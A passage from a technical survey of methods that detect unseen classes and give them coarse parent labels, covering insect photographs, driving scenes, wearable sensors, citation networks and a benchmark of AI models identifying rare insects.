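If an okapi gets a logit of 5 for zebra and 6 for zebra's exit, this probability is 0.73. In training, an image of a known species lowers that species' exit logit, while an image of an auxiliary species raises the exit logits of the few known species it most resembles. The okapi can therefore be detected as new even if it resembles known animals, as long as it falls outside the boundary around zebras.

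The table shows AUROC for three kinds of unknown insect in a Central American dataset. The local species come from the same region as the known ones.

| Version | Local species | Species from elsewhere | Insects other than moths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known species only | 92.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| With auxiliary species and exits | 95.6% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Full CUBE | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
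| Full CUBE with location data | 96.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

Auxiliary species and exits added two to four points. The network already reached 93% on local species without them, so most of the gap between CUBE and the 75% to 77% that Lang and colleagues measured on insects probably comes from differences in the data and the network.

The last version also checks whether the predicted species is known to occur where the photograph was taken. This helps most with species from elsewhere. On images from a separate source, Barro Colorado Island, adding location lowered AUROC from 96.1% to 95.7%. CUBE also compares each image with the names of known species, genera and families, using a model trained on images and text. It uses this comparison only to help decide whether an image is of a known species and, if so, which one, though the comparison could also be a starting point for naming the family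 of a new species.

### Driving

*Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2025) introduces BOUND, a system that finds objects in an image and gives unknown ones a coarse label. In the paper's example, a car should wait for an unfamiliar deer because it may step into the road, but drive around an unfamiliar construction barrier because it will stay where it is.

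BOUND has a harder task than the classifiers described so far because it must locate the okapi before classifying it. Ordinary detectors learn to ignore everything unlabelled in the training images, so if an unlabelled okapi appears in the background of a photograph of lions, they learn that it is not an object. For unlabelled regions, BOUND instead trains the network to give low scores to panda, lion and zebra but does not train the score for animal. It then classifies a region as an unknown animal if the score for animal is high and the scores for its sub-classes are low.

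BOUND also links each class to its parent. Each class c first gets its own score y_c between 0 and 1, and the final score is

y_c × (y_parent)^α.

If zebra scores 0.6 and animal scores 0.9, the final score for zebra is 0.54 when α is 1. If animal scores 0.2 instead, the final score for zebra drops to 0.12. The network learns a separate α for each class because some classes resemble their parent more than others. For example, a sparrow looks more like a typical bird than a penguin does.

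BOUND was motivated by driving but tested on everyday photographs. The table gives the share of unknown objects that BOUND found and the share of the found objects that it assigned to the right parent. Multiplying the two gives the share of all unknown objects that it found and assigned correctly. The first two rows cover three stages of training, each with more known classes than the last.

| Test | Found | Right parent, if found | Found and placed correctly |
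|---|---|---|---|
| 80 classes, related classes spread over the stages | 21–22% | 15–30% | 3–6% |
| 80 classes, related classes kept together | 23–28% | 4–5% | about 1% |
| About 1,200 classes, three-level tree | 27% | 80% | 21% |
| About 1,200 classes, five-level tree | 26% | 38% | 10% |

The second row is so low because of how the test assigns classes. If all the animals are known and all the foods are unknown, the network has no examples of food to learn from. By the definition of the closest known ancestor, the correct answer for an unknown food would be the root, as it is for the teapot. But BOUND's test counts only "food" as correct, which no method could learn from those training images.

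The last two rows come from a random split, in which most unknown classes have known relatives. The three-level tree gives much better results, and it may be detailed enough for driving, where broad distinctions like animal and debris are the useful ones. Finding the objects is still the larger problem, since BOUND missed about three quarters of them in every test. Zhang, Lu and Betz explain that the detector learns what an object is from the known classes, so it tends to overlook things that resemble none of them, which on a road could include strange debris.

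Linking class and parent did not improve the choice of parent. When the researchers set α to zero, which removes the link, BOUND found slightly fewer unknown objects but assigned more of those it found to the right parent. The share of objects both found and placed correctly hardly changed.

*Open-set object detection* (2024) introduces OpenImagesRoad, a driving dataset of about 228,000 images that divides each broad class into known and unknown classes, with 50 known and 113 unknown in total. It gives all the unknown classes a single label, but each belongs to a broad class, so researchers could restore the broad-class labels and test whether a model places unknown road objects in the right broad class.

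Lu, Mohan and colleagues (2026) test *Hyp2Former*, a system that outlines every object in an image, on street scenes. It represents objects in hyperbolic space, where each known class has a reference point and each broader class's point is the average of its children's points. An outlined region that matches no known class becomes a candidate unknown object if its nearest reference point belongs to an object class rather than a background such as road or sky. Candidates closest to a broad class rank highest.

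Hyp2Former was trained on ordinary street scenes from Cityscapes and tested on Lost&Found, which shows roads with unfamiliar hazards placed on them. The usual score, panoptic quality, multiplies how well a system finds objects by how accurately it outlines the ones it finds. For unknown objects, Hyp2Former scored 12.1% (17.1% for finding them × 71.0% for outlining them), compared with 11.2% for the next-best system. Its outlines were fairly accurate, but it missed many hazards or raised false alarms.

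Searching for unknown objects lowered Hyp2Former's score for known classes from 59.2% to 53.9%. The score of P2F, the next-best system, fell further, from 59.4% to 45.3%. Hyp2Former was also faster, processing 6.5 images per second on the same graphics card, compared with 1.0 for P2F.

Before the final step that ranks candidates, the score for unknown objects was 11.3% with a four-level tree and 8.0% with a three-level tree, in which all objects share one parent. A five-level tree also did worse than the four-level tree, which Lu and colleagues attribute to broader classes with too few children.

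Hyp2Former uses the tree to find unknown objects but labels them all "unknown". Using the nearest reference points to assign a coarse label instead would not always be safe. In one example, the nearest known class to a rubbish container was truck, so a car that used this label might wait for the container to move. Coarse labels have worked better for traffic signs, in Ruiz and Serrat's work with prototypes.

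### Wearable sensors

People do many more activities in a day than any labelled sensor dataset covers. If a classifier can't identify the exact activity in a recording, "something like cycling or running" is still more informative than "unknown". *Hi-OSCAR* gives such answers using motion sensors on the lower back and forearm. Its main dataset covers 19 activities in about 40 hours of recordings.

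No standard hierarchy of activities exists, so the researchers build one from the data:

1. Train the network for five epochs on the known activities.
2. Compute the average feature vector of each activity.
3. Merge the two activities or groups with the most similar directions in feature space.
4. Repeat until a single group remains, which is the root.

Every internal node in the resulting tree has two children and no name, so users have to interpret an answer at that node by looking at the activities beneath it. Activities with similar signals are close together in the tree, even if people wouldn't group them by meaning.

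The method records the entropies of the known training samples at each node. A new sample stops at a node where its entropy is above a chosen percentile of that node's values. The researchers measured how far the answers for withheld activities were from the correct place in the hierarchy, weighting each edge by how different the merged groups were. Without weights, train and car would be four edges apart, the same distance as throwing and walking.

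On average, the 85th percentile gave the closest answers. The researchers found this value using the withheld activities, which they had also included when building the tree, so someone with only known activities couldn't choose it this way. The setting is also strict, because each node would stop about 15% of known samples. If failures at different nodes were independent, only about half of known samples would get through four nodes.

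*Hi-OSCAR* was worst at detecting running as new, but its answers for running were very close to the correct place in the tree because it confused running with a very similar known activity. That mistake would matter little to someone who only needs to know roughly how a person was moving.

The researchers also compared trees from different sources. The table shows the average AUROC when tram, cycling or sitting was the withheld activity.

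| Source of the tree | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clustering of the network's features | 77% |
| Clustering of simple statistics, such as mean and variance | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5, from the activity names | 71% |
| No tree | 68% |
| ChatGPT 4.5, from the activity names | 62% |
| WordNet | 62% |

Two of the three trees based on names did worse than no tree. Results varied by about ten points between test runs, so the ranking is uncertain, and the best tree did not beat Gemini's by a statistically significant margin. The choice of tree barely affected accuracy on known activities.

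### Text, citation networks and fraud

For text, a language model can suggest a name for the new class itself, which is more specific than the parent. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models*, test this mainly on networks of research papers linked by citations. "Coarse-to-fine" refers to two stages of classification, not to a tree of classes. The method works as follows:

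1. GPT-4o reads each paper and decides whether its topic is on the list of known topics. If not, it suggests another topic and states its confidence.
2. A second network, which also uses the citations, trains on the labelled papers and on those that GPT-4o confidently placed outside the list. It then decides which papers are new.
3. The method merges similar suggestions into a short list of new topics, and GPT-4o picks one for each new paper.

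When the known topics cover most of a field, the first stage uses something close to a hierarchy. GPT-4o names the broader category of the known topics, then lists other topics in it. Given panda, lion and zebra, it would output "animal" and might then list okapi, giraffe and elephant. This provides candidates for the novel sub-classes before the model has received an example of one.

On Cora, a set of 2,708 papers on machine learning, the researchers hid two of seven topics. The method recognised 96% of the papers on hidden topics as new and assigned 87% of the others to the correct topic. GPT-4o alone recognised 58% of the papers on hidden topics, so the second network improved detection considerably. Part of this gain comes from training on GPT-4o's judgements of the test papers. The method therefore suits sorting an existing collection, and these results don't show how well it would handle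 a single paper that arrives later.

Naming the new topics was harder. With two hidden topics in each dataset, the method named the right one for about 70% of the new papers on Cora and Citeseer, 58% on WikiCS and 48% on DBLP. On news headlines, accuracy ranged from 66% for crime to 17% for home and living. A correct broad category might be more useful than an unreliable name, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure how often the method gets the broad category right.

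They also mention fraud detection as a use. Phishing, insider threats and money laundering call for different responses, and a single label for everything unknown hides the differences. Identifying the known family closest to a new piece of malware would also be useful, because related programs often share code and behaviour. But people who commit fraud or write malware try to avoid detection, while researchers don't try to hide what their papers are about, so accuracy on paper topics is a poor guide to accuracy in either use.

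### When the model has already seen the novel class

If a model was trained on images and text from the web, its training data probably included okapis, even if its user lists only panda, lion and zebra as classes. The model can recognise an okapi and then check whether "okapi" is on the list, rather than having to detect that the animal is unfamiliar. Hiding a class from the labelled training data, as most benchmarks do, therefore no longer tests how such a model handles classes absent from all its training data.

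Lu and colleagues point out that systems which find objects from text descriptions can recognise only what their pretraining covered, and that users may have no description of an unknown object to give them. A species that was not in the pretraining data therefore still has to be detected as new.

A model can also miss a hidden class that its training data covered. GPT-4o was surely trained on text about machine learning, but when "machine learning" and "human–computer interaction" were the hidden topics on Citeseer, it recognised only 48% of those papers as outside the list of known topics. The list may partly explain this result, because it included "artificial intelligence", where someone could reasonably place a machine-learning paper. In a proper hierarchy, "artificial intelligence" would be the parent of "machine learning" and the correct coarse answer for such a paper.

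*TerraIncognita* is meant to test models on insect species they have not seen. It has 237 photographs of 100 rare species, mostly from field trips in Central and South America, and 200 photographs of 100 better-known ones. The rare species count as "novel" because few or no labelled images of them were available for training, though they may be known to science. Chiranjeevi and colleagues asked 12 models to give the order, family, genus and species of each insect and to answer "Unknown" wherever they were uncertain. A model counted as correct on a known insect if it named any species, and on a novel one if it answered "Unknown" at the appropriate level.

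| Model | Correct on known insects | Correct on novel insects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 55% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47% | 68% |
| o3 | 32% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 88% |

Three models tied for the best score on novel insects, 88%, and one of them never named a species for a known insect. Always answering "Unknown" at the species level would probably also score 88%, since the experts identified 12 of the 100 novel species. The other models differ mostly in how readily they name a species. GPT-4o withheld a species name for 83% of the known insects, about as often as for the novel ones, so it showed little sign of telling the two groups apart.

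The species names were also nearly always wrong. On known insects, o3 had an F1 of 100% for the order, 44% for the family, 14% for the genus and 1% for the species, so users of such a model would do better to rely only on the order. An entomologist who reviewed the models' explanations found that they sometimes mentioned body parts that weren't visible in the photograph, or named a species without enough evidence (over-prediction).

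All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may have trained on the benchmark's photographs, which are public. Chiranjeevi and colleagues planned for this by committing to replace about a quarter of the images every three months for at least a year.
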